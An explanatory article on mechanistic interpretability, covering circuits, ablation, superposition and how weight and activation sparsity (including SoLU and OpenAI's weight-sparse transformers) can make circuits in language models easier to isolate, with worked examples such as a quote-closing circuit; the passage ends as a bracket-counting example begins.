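# Sparsity and Modularity as Aids to Analysing Subnetworks in Neural Networks

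## Subnetworks, and why they are hard to isolate

Sparsity and modularity can make it easier to find and study the part of a neural network that performs a particular task. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets by repeated correction on examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so an engineer who trains a network to complete sentences may have no idea how it produces "she" rather than "he", despite knowing the training rule, the data and every final number. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to recover such procedures from the numbers. Much of this research takes one task at a time, first finding the part of the network that performs it and then working out how that part operates. Even the first step is hard in an ordinary trained network, because the work of any one task tends to spread over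 many parts that also serve other tasks.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a single number, its activation, which changes with the input. To compute it, the network multiplies the activations of the previous layer by weights (one weight per connection), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For unit *j*, with incoming activations $a_i$, weights $w_{ji}$ and constant $b_j$:

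$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary. A weight of zero therefore removes one unit's direct influence on another for every input, while an activation of zero removes a unit's contribution only for the current input. The network forms a graph whose nodes are units, with an edge between two nodes wherever the weight between them is not zero. In a dense network nearly all the weights are nonzero, so the graph has nearly every possible edge.

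Most current work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list. A single entry in the list is a channel, and channels also count as nodes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer in two steps, where *h* is the residual stream:

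$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\mathrm{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Since each step only adds to the stream, the final stream equals the numbers that encode the input plus the sum of what all the components contributed. This makes the network easier to analyse, because it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed.

The attention part, Attn, moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value at every position. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the positions it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the query's position.

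The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works at each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where the matrix $W_1$ usually maps the residual stream into a much wider layer of units and $W_2$ maps the result back. The units of this wide middle layer are called the transformer's neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so there is some reason to treat a single unit as a natural piece of the computation. There is less reason to treat a channel of the residual stream this way. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation there singles out the individual axes, so a meaningful quantity may lie along a direction that cuts across many channels.

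Finally, normalisation makes subnetworks harder to isolate. Before a component reads from the stream, the network rescales the numbers to keep their overall size within a steady range. For a fixed input, this is roughly multiplication by a constant, and analysts often fold most of it into the neighbouring weights. But the constant depends on all the channels, so a change in one channel slightly alters what every component receives from the others.

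### From subnetwork to circuit

A subnetwork is a subset of a network's units and the connections among them. It need not do anything useful, so even a hundred units drawn at random form a subnetwork. A circuit is a subnetwork that someone has proposed as the part of the network that carries out a given task, and the proposal can be wrong.

The best-known circuit in transformers is small enough to describe in full. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C as the next token. Barez and colleagues explain that in a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs, two heads produce this behaviour. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. When the model processes the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position that received information about B, which is the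 position of C, and raises the model's score for C. The nodes of this circuit are whole attention heads, while later sections mostly deal with finer circuits, whose nodes are single units or channels.

To extract a circuit, a researcher first has to pin the task down as a set of prompts and a score *M*. A typical score is the margin by which the model prefers the right next token to a particular wrong one. The researcher then ablates nodes, which means replacing their activations with a constant, and watches the score. For a set of nodes *S* and a prompt *x*, the effect of ablation is

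$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x)\text{ with } S \text{ ablated}\big)$$

averaged over the prompts. If the effect is close to zero, the nodes can go. The researcher keeps removing nodes for as long as the score stays above some chosen level, and the set that remains is the candidate circuit.

Ideally, the subnetwork would be the smallest set of nodes or edges that still performs the task. Checking every set is infeasible because 20 nodes already have more than a million subsets, and each further node doubles the number. Practical methods therefore approximate the search. One works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time, discarding an edge if its removal changes the score by less than a threshold. A much faster one uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Others freeze the network's weights and train a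 mask that switches nodes or edges on and off. Barez and colleagues report that learned masks usually find smaller circuits than the other methods, but that the outcome depends on chance and on settings such as the learning rate. All of these methods can stop at a set that is larger than necessary.

The choice of constant can change the result of an ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the node's average over some collection of inputs. Suppose a unit's activation stays between 4.8 and 5.2 whatever the input. Zero ablation removes a value that later layers depend on, so performance on the task may collapse even though the unit carried almost no information about it. Mean ablation holds the activation near 5 and removes only the small variation around it, so it comes closer to testing whether the task depends on how the unit responds to the input.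 But mean ablation can miss a unit that the task depends on. If the task requires an activation of 5 on every prompt in the collection, the average is also 5 and ablation changes nothing. The average therefore has to come from inputs on which the unit varies.

Ablation can also test whether a set of nodes is sufficient or necessary for a task. The set is sufficient if the network still performs the task when everything outside the set is ablated, and necessary if the network fails when only the set is ablated. A set can meet either condition without meeting the other. If two units each carry the answer to a question and later layers can use either one, each unit alone is sufficient but not necessary, because the other can replace it. In the A B C example, the second-layer head is necessary but not sufficient, because without the first-layer head it has no trace to detect.

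The extraction procedure above keeps a small set of components that still works, so it tests only for sufficiency. Testing for necessity means removing that set and checking whether the behaviour survives, which it often does because the network has a second route to the same answer. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Even a circuit that passes both tests may reach the right answers differently from the full network.

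### Why circuits in dense networks are large and overlap

Many units in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each unit would fire for a single visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some units in real networks do behave like this, but Anthropic found them to be rare in large language models. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition of a polysemantic unit: changing its activation must also affect the model's behaviour with respect to each of the things it responds to. A unit that meets this condition belongs to several circuits at once, so ablating it to study one task disturbs the others. Its incoming weights are also mixed together, with nothing to distinguish the ones that matter for the task being studied.

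The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. (A feature, here, is whatever in the network's activations corresponds to a concept.)

The smallest case that shows how this works has two units and three features. Draw the units as the two axes of a plane and the features as three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, with the first arrow along the first axis. If the features are present with strengths $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3$, the activations of the two units are

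$$u_1 = \alpha_1 - \tfrac12\alpha_2 - \tfrac12\alpha_3, \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\alpha_2 - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\alpha_3$$

A later layer can recover the strength of feature 2 by projecting the activations onto its arrow, which gives $\alpha_2 - \tfrac12\alpha_1 - \tfrac12\alpha_3$. When feature 2 is present alone with strength 1, this projection is 1. The projections for the other two features are −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the projection for each is ½, half its true value. The arrangement therefore causes errors only when features occur together, which is a good trade-off for the network if most features are rare.

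This arrangement makes the network harder to analyse. The first unit now responds to all three features and the second to two of them. A circuit that uses only feature 2 has to include both units, and it shares both with any circuit that uses feature 3. Larger networks can represent far more features this way, because a space of *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions but can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. If networks do represent features this way, a circuit for even a simple task will include many units, most of which are also used for other tasks.

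There is indirect evidence for this picture. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer by training a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. But Barez and colleagues argue that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since the same technique can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

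Polysemanticity does not prove superposition either. If two units represent only two features, and the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the units' axes, each unit responds to both features even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways units can become polysemantic without superposition. The dispute intensified in 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples and that most units in dense networks can be interpreted as they are.

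### How much there is to read

A dense network has an enormous number of connections between its units, whatever the individual units mean. If each layer has 1,000 units and every unit is connected to every unit in the layer before, a single unit has 1,000 direct inputs. Each of those has 1,000 inputs of its own, which makes 1,000,000 two-step paths into the first unit. If each unit has only four inputs, there are just 16 two-step paths. One layer further back, the dense network has a billion paths and the sparse one has 64. A person could trace 16 or even 64 paths by hand, but not a million.

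This count measures how much there is to read, not how easy it is to understand. A unit that averages the brightness of 1,000 pixels has 1,000 inputs but can be described in one line, while a unit with only four inputs, each polysemantic, may have no short description. The count also weights every path equally, although many of the million may carry so little that ablating them would change nothing. It still gives a minimum for the work of checking, because an analyst must confirm that a path is safe to ignore before ignoring it.

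One remedy is to give the network fewer connections, so that each unit has few inputs and each circuit has few edges to follow. The other is to divide the network into groups of units that interact little, so that an analyst can study one group without tracing every path through the rest.

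## What sparsity means, and why it should help

A network can be sparse in its weights, in its activations, or in the groups of units it runs on a given input. It can have any of these properties without the others, and each helps an analyst in a different way.

### Weights, activations and experts

The L0 of a set of numbers is how many of them are not zero. For the weight matrix *W* of a layer, and for the layer's activations *a(x)* on an input *x*,

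$$\|W\|_0 = \#\{(j,i) : w_{ji} \neq 0\}, \qquad \|a(x)\|_0 = \#\{j : a_j(x) \neq 0\}$$

A layer has weight sparsity if $\|W\|_0$ is a small fraction of the number of entries in $W$. It has activation sparsity if, on a typical input, $\|a(x)\|_0$ is a small fraction of the number of units. Expert sparsity applies to mixture-of-experts models, which divide a layer's units into groups called experts and run only a few of them on each input. It is measured by the fraction of experts that run, such as 2 out of 64.

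Take a layer with four inputs, four ReLU units, no constants and the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ -2 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -2 & 3 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

All 16 weights are nonzero, so the layer is dense. But if every input equals 1, the four totals are 2, −1, −1 and −1, and after the ReLU only the first unit is active. The weights have an L0 of 16 and the activations an L0 of 1. If we set every weight off the diagonal to zero, the weights have an L0 of 4, but the same input makes all four units active, each at 3.

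To illustrate expert sparsity, we can restore the 16 weights and treat the top two rows as one expert and the bottom two as another. If the model runs only the top expert on this input, it uses eight weights and skips the other eight, but it still needs the skipped weights for inputs that go to the bottom expert. This is why Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense.

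Activation sparsity mainly helps an analyst studying one input vector at a time. If only the second entry is 1 and the rest are 0, the dense layer again has one active unit, but now it is the second. A circuit that covers both input vectors must include both units and their eight incoming edges, and explaining why the other units stay inactive also requires the remaining weights. In the diagonal layer, each of these two units has one incoming edge, whatever the input.

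### How to make a network sparse

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise L0, the number of nonzero weights, because L0 has no useful gradient. L0 stays the same as a weight shrinks from 3 to 0.01, and drops by one only when the weight reaches exactly zero. The usual substitutes are an L1 penalty, a top-k rule and a learned mask.

An L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum|w|$ to the loss, where λ sets its strength. To see the effect on one weight, suppose the loss without the penalty is $\tfrac12(w-w^*)^2$, so that the best value is $w^*$. With the penalty, the best value becomes

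$$w = \mathrm{sign}(w^*)\,\max(|w^*| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

If λ is 0.5, the L1 penalty changes weights that would have been 3, 2 and 0.3 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0. It pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so a weight that contributes little goes all the way to zero. Each weight that survives ends up 0.5 below its unpenalised value. A penalty on L0 itself, which adds 0.5 for each nonzero weight, would give 3, 2 and 0. A penalty on the square of the weight, $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, would give 2, 1.33 and 0.2. It shrinks all three weights without removing any, because its force weakens as a weight gets smaller.

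Training can also lower an L1 penalty on activations without making them sparser. Halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This halves the unit's contribution to the penalty, but the unit is still active on just as many inputs. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty on the activations of their sparse autoencoder and gave each feature direction a length of one, which prevents this rescaling.

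A top-k rule fixes L0 in advance. After each training step, the training program keeps the *k* weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 4, this reduces the matrix above to its diagonal, and the surviving weights keep their full size. Gao and colleagues train their models this way. They still compute gradients for the zeroed weights, so one can grow back and displace another weight. The same rule works on activations, though the surviving units then vary with the input. The rule's weakness is that size is only a rough guide to importance. A weight of 0.5 on an activation of 10 contributes 5 to the next unit, while a weight of 2 on an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.2. If only one of them could stay, the rule would keep the weight of 2.

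A learned mask separates whether a connection exists from how strong it is. Each weight *w* gets a gate *m* that is either 0 or 1, and the network uses the product *mw*. Training penalises the number of open gates but not the strength of the open connections. Because a gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful slope, training needs a smooth substitute. One option is to use the hard gate to compute the network's output and a smooth S-shaped curve to compute the training updates. Another is to open each gate at random with a probability $p_i$. The expected number of open gates is then $\sum p_i$, which changes smoothly with the probabilities.

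Gates can also start soft and harden during training. *NeurCAM* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2024), a clustering method, uses such gates to choose which input features its model may use. Each gate starts as a weighted mixture of all the features and gradually shifts all its weight onto one. This hardening often made the clustering much worse, so Upadhya and Cohen added a penalty for moving away from the clusters that the soft version had found.

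Learned masks can be hard to train in language models too. Gao and colleagues compared their top-k rule with random gates on a toy language task. Under a strong penalty, the gated model often closed all its gates and stopped learning, so the researchers had to set a lower bound on the penalty. Even then, the gated model had a slightly higher loss than the top-k model at every sparsity level.

### Sparse units can be unreadable, and dense ones readable

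All these methods count connections or measure their size, and none takes account of what the connections mean. Suppose a unit has only two nonzero incoming weights, one from a cat detector and one from a car detector:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{cat} + \text{car})$$

The unit is polysemantic even though it is about as sparse as a unit can be. When its activation is 1, we can't tell from that number whether the picture contains a cat or a car. Bricken and colleagues mention a similar real unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

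Sparsity does help a little here, because an analyst who understands both detectors can immediately describe the unit as "cat or car". Describing a unit with a thousand inputs would take much longer. But sparsity only helps in this way if the inputs are themselves monosemantic.

The opposite case is the unit mentioned earlier that averages the brightness of every pixel, which is dense but easy to describe. Suppose the image has 1,024 pixels and no unit may have more than four inputs. To compute the same average, the network needs 256 units that each average four pixels, then 64 units that average those, then 16, then 4, then 1. That makes 341 units and 1,364 edges in place of one unit with 1,024 edges, and the computation is harder to recognise. Gao and colleagues allowed an exception of this kind in their sparse models, a dense table of scores for which token tends to follow which. They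 reasoned that the table is very simple to interpret and that the sparse weights then don't have to store the same information.

### The argument for weight sparsity

Sparsity alone does not make a unit readable, so the case for it has to be that training under a limit on edges tends to produce readable circuits. The reasoning is that circuits with more edges are harder to read, and that a network with few edges is less likely to spread one concept over many units. Each task should therefore end up with a small circuit, separate from the circuits for other tasks.

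Some evidence from outside neural networks suggests that larger models are harder to read. Upadhya and Cohen cite user studies of decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions about the input. People found trees with more endpoints significantly harder to follow, and took significantly longer to analyse trees that used more features. Form also matters. When the number of features was similar, people liked decision trees less than explanations that add up a separate contribution from each feature. But people may prefer an explanation without understanding it better, and decision trees are very different from circuits in a transformer, so these studies support only the claim that smaller is easier when the form is the same. Gao and colleagues call circuit size a proxy for interpretability, and they checked it by working through several circuits by hand.

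Spreading a concept over more channels takes more edges. Suppose three units write a concept to the residual stream and five units read it. If the concept occupies one channel, this takes eight edges. If it occupies four channels, and every writer and reader uses all four, it takes 32. Under a tight limit on edges, a network that keeps the concept in one channel can use the other 24 to lower its loss elsewhere. Gao and colleagues give essentially this reason for expecting their models to use few channels and few neurons per concept.

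But the same arithmetic does not stop a network from putting several concepts into one unit, and pressure towards sparsity can even encourage it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemanticity can arise by accident from sparse regularisation (a penalty that favours sparsity) or from noise. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) adds, from the same work, that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even in a network with enough capacity for every concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues, using toy models, that sparse autoencoders become polysemantic because some concepts tend to occur together. If two concepts usually appear together, one active unit can represent both instead of two. This result shows that sparsity can work against monosemanticity, but it concerns a limit on activations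 and does not show what a limit on edges would do.

The expectation of separate circuits is the weakest part of the argument, because limiting the number of edges favours circuits that share parts. Suppose two tasks both depend on whether the current token is inside quotation marks, and a detector for this needs four incoming edges. Sharing one detector uses four edges instead of the eight needed for two copies. This kind of sharing is fairly harmless because the detector still has a single meaning, but the two circuits are no longer separate.

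A limit on edges can also favour merging unrelated concepts into one unit. Suppose a cat detector and a car detector each have two incoming edges and send edges to the same three later units. Separately, they use ten edges, while a merged unit uses seven. Merging saves edges here because the two concepts have the same destinations. When their destinations differ, later units need extra edges to tell the concepts apart, and the saving shrinks or disappears.

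Gao and colleagues' results fit this mixed picture. In their sparse models, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially on harder tasks, though far less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition among a few nodes may be the better solution for the network. On this reasoning, we have more reason to expect small circuits than separate ones.

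### Softmax Linear Units

An earlier attempt to build readable language models worked on activations instead of weights. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers of a transformer. The usual function there, GELU, is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. It multiplies each neuron's total by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the factor depend on every neuron in the layer:

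$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The factors add up to one, so a neuron with a large total suppresses the rest. For example, the totals (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that puts all its strength into one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. If it spreads the same strength evenly, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron drops to ¼. The design therefore favours features that line up with single neurons. It makes most activations small, but it does not lower their L0, because the factors are never exactly zero.

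Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary transformers at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They drew 60 neurons at random from each model. For each neuron, one of the researchers, without knowing which model it came from, looked at about 20 passages of text that activated it strongly and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons passed in the ordinary transformers and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the difference was smaller, with 33 per cent passing in the ordinary transformer and 42 per cent in the SoLU model. Elhage and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

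On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. Each SoLU model then performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent. Results on downstream tests were similar overall, with SoLU somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse at trivia questions. All the figures for interpretable neurons come from models with the extra LayerNorm. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model on interpretability, so part of the gain was not due to SoLU.

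Unfortunately, the LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. It gives the same output for (4, 1, 1, 0) as for (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0), because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any overall change of scale. The sum in the denominator of SoLU is one such change of scale, so it cancels too:

$$\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)\big) = \mathrm{LN}\big(x \cdot e^{x}\big)$$

A feature spread over many neurons comes out of SoLU very small, and the LayerNorm makes it large again before it reaches later layers. Elhage and colleagues suspect that, in their models, features that line up with neurons dominate whenever they are present, while features spread across neurons matter mostly when no dominant feature is active. An analyst who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could miss the spread-out features and think they understood the layer.

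The direct evidence for this hiding is thin. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and he knew which examples were which. Elhage and colleagues also treat the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came once the models could use spread-out features again. But the researchers first added the LayerNorm to fix problems of scale and optimisation, and it may have helped for that reason as well.

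They later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability too. In a note added after publication, they warn that looking at a neuron's strong activations shows only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. It may have other meanings when it fires weakly, especially in a model whose design pushes strong activations to have a single meaning.

Bricken and colleagues later went much further, training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a toy example in which four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A but must split its probability equally among three tokens otherwise, for an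 average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. They concluded that changes of architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic as long as it is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, which this example also uses.

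The toy case depends on a shortage of neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly explains polysemantic units as the result of features competing for a limited number of dimensions. If edges are limited instead of neurons, the monosemantic solution is better in this example. The neuron that fires on A and B needs two incoming edges and two outgoing ones. With the same four edges, a network with one more neuron can give A and B a neuron each. It then predicts both perfectly and guesses only between C and D, which halves the loss to about 0.35.

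## Training transformers with few nonzero weights

In toy examples, a limit on edges sometimes favours units with one meaning, but this doesn't establish whether a language model trained under such a limit ends up with circuits that people can read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training transformers with nearly all their weights set to zero and extracting the circuits for 20 small tasks. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

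### Training under a limit on edges

The models are close in design to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues trained them on 35 billion tokens of Python code written by larger OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code. They hoped that simple code would bring out interesting circuits in small models, but did not test this.

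Each training step begins with an ordinary update. The optimiser, AdamW, keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and a running average *v* of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction that matters only early in training, it changes the weight *w* to

$$w' = w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

where η is the learning rate, λ sets a slight pull towards zero, and the constant ε (0.1 in these models) keeps updates small for weights with very small gradients. The training program then applies the top-k rule to each weight matrix separately, so every matrix ends up with the same fraction of nonzero weights. The limit also covers the token embeddings (the numbers that encode each input token) and the constants that units add to their totals.

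A zeroed weight therefore starts every step at zero, and it stays nonzero only if a single update makes it larger in size than the smallest surviving weight. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and the smallest surviving weight has size 0.04. If the fraction in the formula is 0.9 for a zeroed weight, that weight reaches a size of 0.045 and replaces the smallest surviving one. If the fraction is 0.5, the weight reaches only 0.025 and is set back to zero. The program does not reset the running averages when it zeroes a weight, so gradients that keep the same sign over many steps can still build up to a large update.

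The limit on nonzero weights starts with all weights allowed and tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. Imposing the final limit at the first step would select the surviving weights largely by their random starting sizes. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need a higher learning rate, so they multiplied the usual schedule by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, which grows about 32-fold as the fraction of nonzero weights, $L_0$, falls from 1 to 1 in 1,000. Without this factor, the gradual tightening brought no benefit.

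The program never lets a neuron or attention channel drop below four nonzero weights, because units with too few connections tend to go dead. The researchers later found that this rule raised the loss, and they were not sure they would use it again. They also found a bug that made the embeddings sparse abruptly midway through training, but they kept it because fixing it made the results very slightly worse.

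The models also have mild activation sparsity. Only the largest quarter of activations by absolute value pass through at the neurons, queries, keys and values, and wherever a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The residual stream itself has no such limit. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between performance and circuit size, but too much made it worse. For normalisation, the models only divide by the typical size of the activations, because subtracting the average, as LayerNorm does, would make zeros nonzero.

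### Extracting the circuits

Gao and colleagues define nodes as finely as the architecture allows. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's query, key or value, or one residual channel at the point where a component reads it or writes to it. The same residual channel can therefore count as several nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one, has three nodes and two edges.

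Each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the model must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string. The prompts come in pairs with different right answers, and the two prompts in a pair differ only in the part that decides the answer, such as the opening quotation mark.

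To find the circuit for a task, the researchers freeze the model's weights and give every node *i* an adjustable number $\tau_i$. The node stays in the circuit if $\tau_i$ is positive. Otherwise its activation $x_i$ gives way to its average over the pretraining data, $\bar{x}_i$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

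One mask applies to all prompts and token positions. Gao and colleagues stress this because some other methods produce a separate circuit for each prompt.

The mask has to shrink the circuit without spoiling the task, so training minimises the task loss plus a charge for every node kept:

$$\text{task loss} + c\sum_i m_i$$

The search for settings starts with *c* at 0.0001. At that value, removing ten nodes is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than 0.001. As with other hard gates, training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve as a surrogate gradient. The standard curve has a slope of 0.25 at $\tau_i = 0$ and about 0.20 at 1 or −1. Training keeps every $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, so a node that has dropped out still gets a usable gradient and can return.

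After training the mask, the researchers adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15. This loss means giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent, while guessing evenly between the two options would give a loss of 0.69. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final scores because pruned models tend to be over- or underconfident, though they are unsure whether this step is principled. They run the search 256 times for each model and task, with different settings. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those found by ranking nodes with a gradient-based estimate of importance.

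The choice of ablation affects which nodes stay in the circuit. Activation patching, an alternative to mean ablation, replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching would leave all information about the name in place, so the search would miss the nodes that copy the name to where the model uses it. Mean ablation removes that information, so the circuit has to include those nodes. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but gave circuits that the researchers found unsatisfying.

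### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss, so the two predicted Python about equally well in general. They extracted circuits for every task at a range of target losses. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

The dense model's circuit would have more edges than the sparse model's even if both had the same number of nodes. Suppose each circuit contains ten residual channels and ten neurons that read from them. The dense circuit has 100 edges, because every neuron reads every channel. If each neuron in the sparse circuit reads two of the ten channels, that circuit has 20 edges. Some of the 16-fold difference could therefore come from fewer edges between a similar number of nodes, so the ratio does not show that each task depends on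 a sixteenth as many nodes. It is still a fair measure of how many connections an analyst would have to explain.

The circuits in the sparse models that the researchers compared still averaged hundreds to thousands of edges across the tasks, depending on the model. The much smaller circuits that they drew in full are exceptions. They chose three tasks for closer study because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each, partly removing leftover nodes by hand.

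Reaching the target loss shows that a circuit is sufficient for its task. To test necessity, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes in the full model. Performance collapsed, and it fell slightly further when they removed larger circuits. This result is stronger than those usually obtained for circuits in dense networks, but it does not establish that the circuit computes the answer as the full model does. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) disputes that circuits found with this pruning method do so.

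### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit decides whether a string that began with `("` or `('` should end with `")` or `')`. Each of these pairs of characters is a single token. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the procedure in four steps: encode the two kinds of quote in separate channels, convert them into a signal for "any quote" and a signal for "which quote", copy the second signal to the end of the string, and predict the matching mark. All of this takes 12 nodes and 9 edges:

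| Stage | Nodes | Edges into these nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 MLP reads the stream | Channels 205 and 207 | 0 |
| Neurons | 2790 and 863 | 2 |
| MLP writes to the stream | Channels 985 and 460 | 4 |
| Layer 10 attention reads the stream | Channels 985 and 460 | 0 |
| Query, key and value of head 82 | One channel each | 2 |
| Attention writes to the stream | Channel 83 | 1 |

The reads have no incoming edges in this count because the residual stream carries a channel from one layer to the next without a weight.

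Neuron 2790 detects the single quote and neuron 863 the double quote. Call their signals *s* and *d*, each 1 when its quote is present and 0 otherwise. Both neurons feed both of the channels that the MLP writes to. If we simplify the weights to 1 and −1, the two channels hold

$$c_{985} = s + d, \qquad c_{460} = d - s$$

Channel 985 is 1 for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. Channel 460 is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, so it records which kind it was. Both are 0 at every other token.

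The attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head gives the highest scores to positions with large keys. Suppose the score is 10 at the opening quote and 0 at the other 99 tokens. The quote then receives $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 99)$, or about 99.6 per cent, of the attention. The head copies the quote's value into channel 83 at the last token, and the sign of that channel determines which closing mark the model predicts.

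To test whether the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the pretraining data. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the output. A constant query therefore accounts for most of the output's contribution, but about 18 per cent depends on the query varying.

The nine edges explain the model's behaviour on the task's prompts better than its handling of strings in general. In ordinary Python code, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. The researchers picked this channel as an unusually clear example. But the circuit has no way to return the channel to zero after a string closes, because the opening quote is still in the context and a constant query would still attend to it. Some other part of the model presumably does this, and the part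 of the query that varies may be involved.

### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The circuit for this task comes from another sparse model, which has about 400 million parameters, including the zeros. Its weights are public as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

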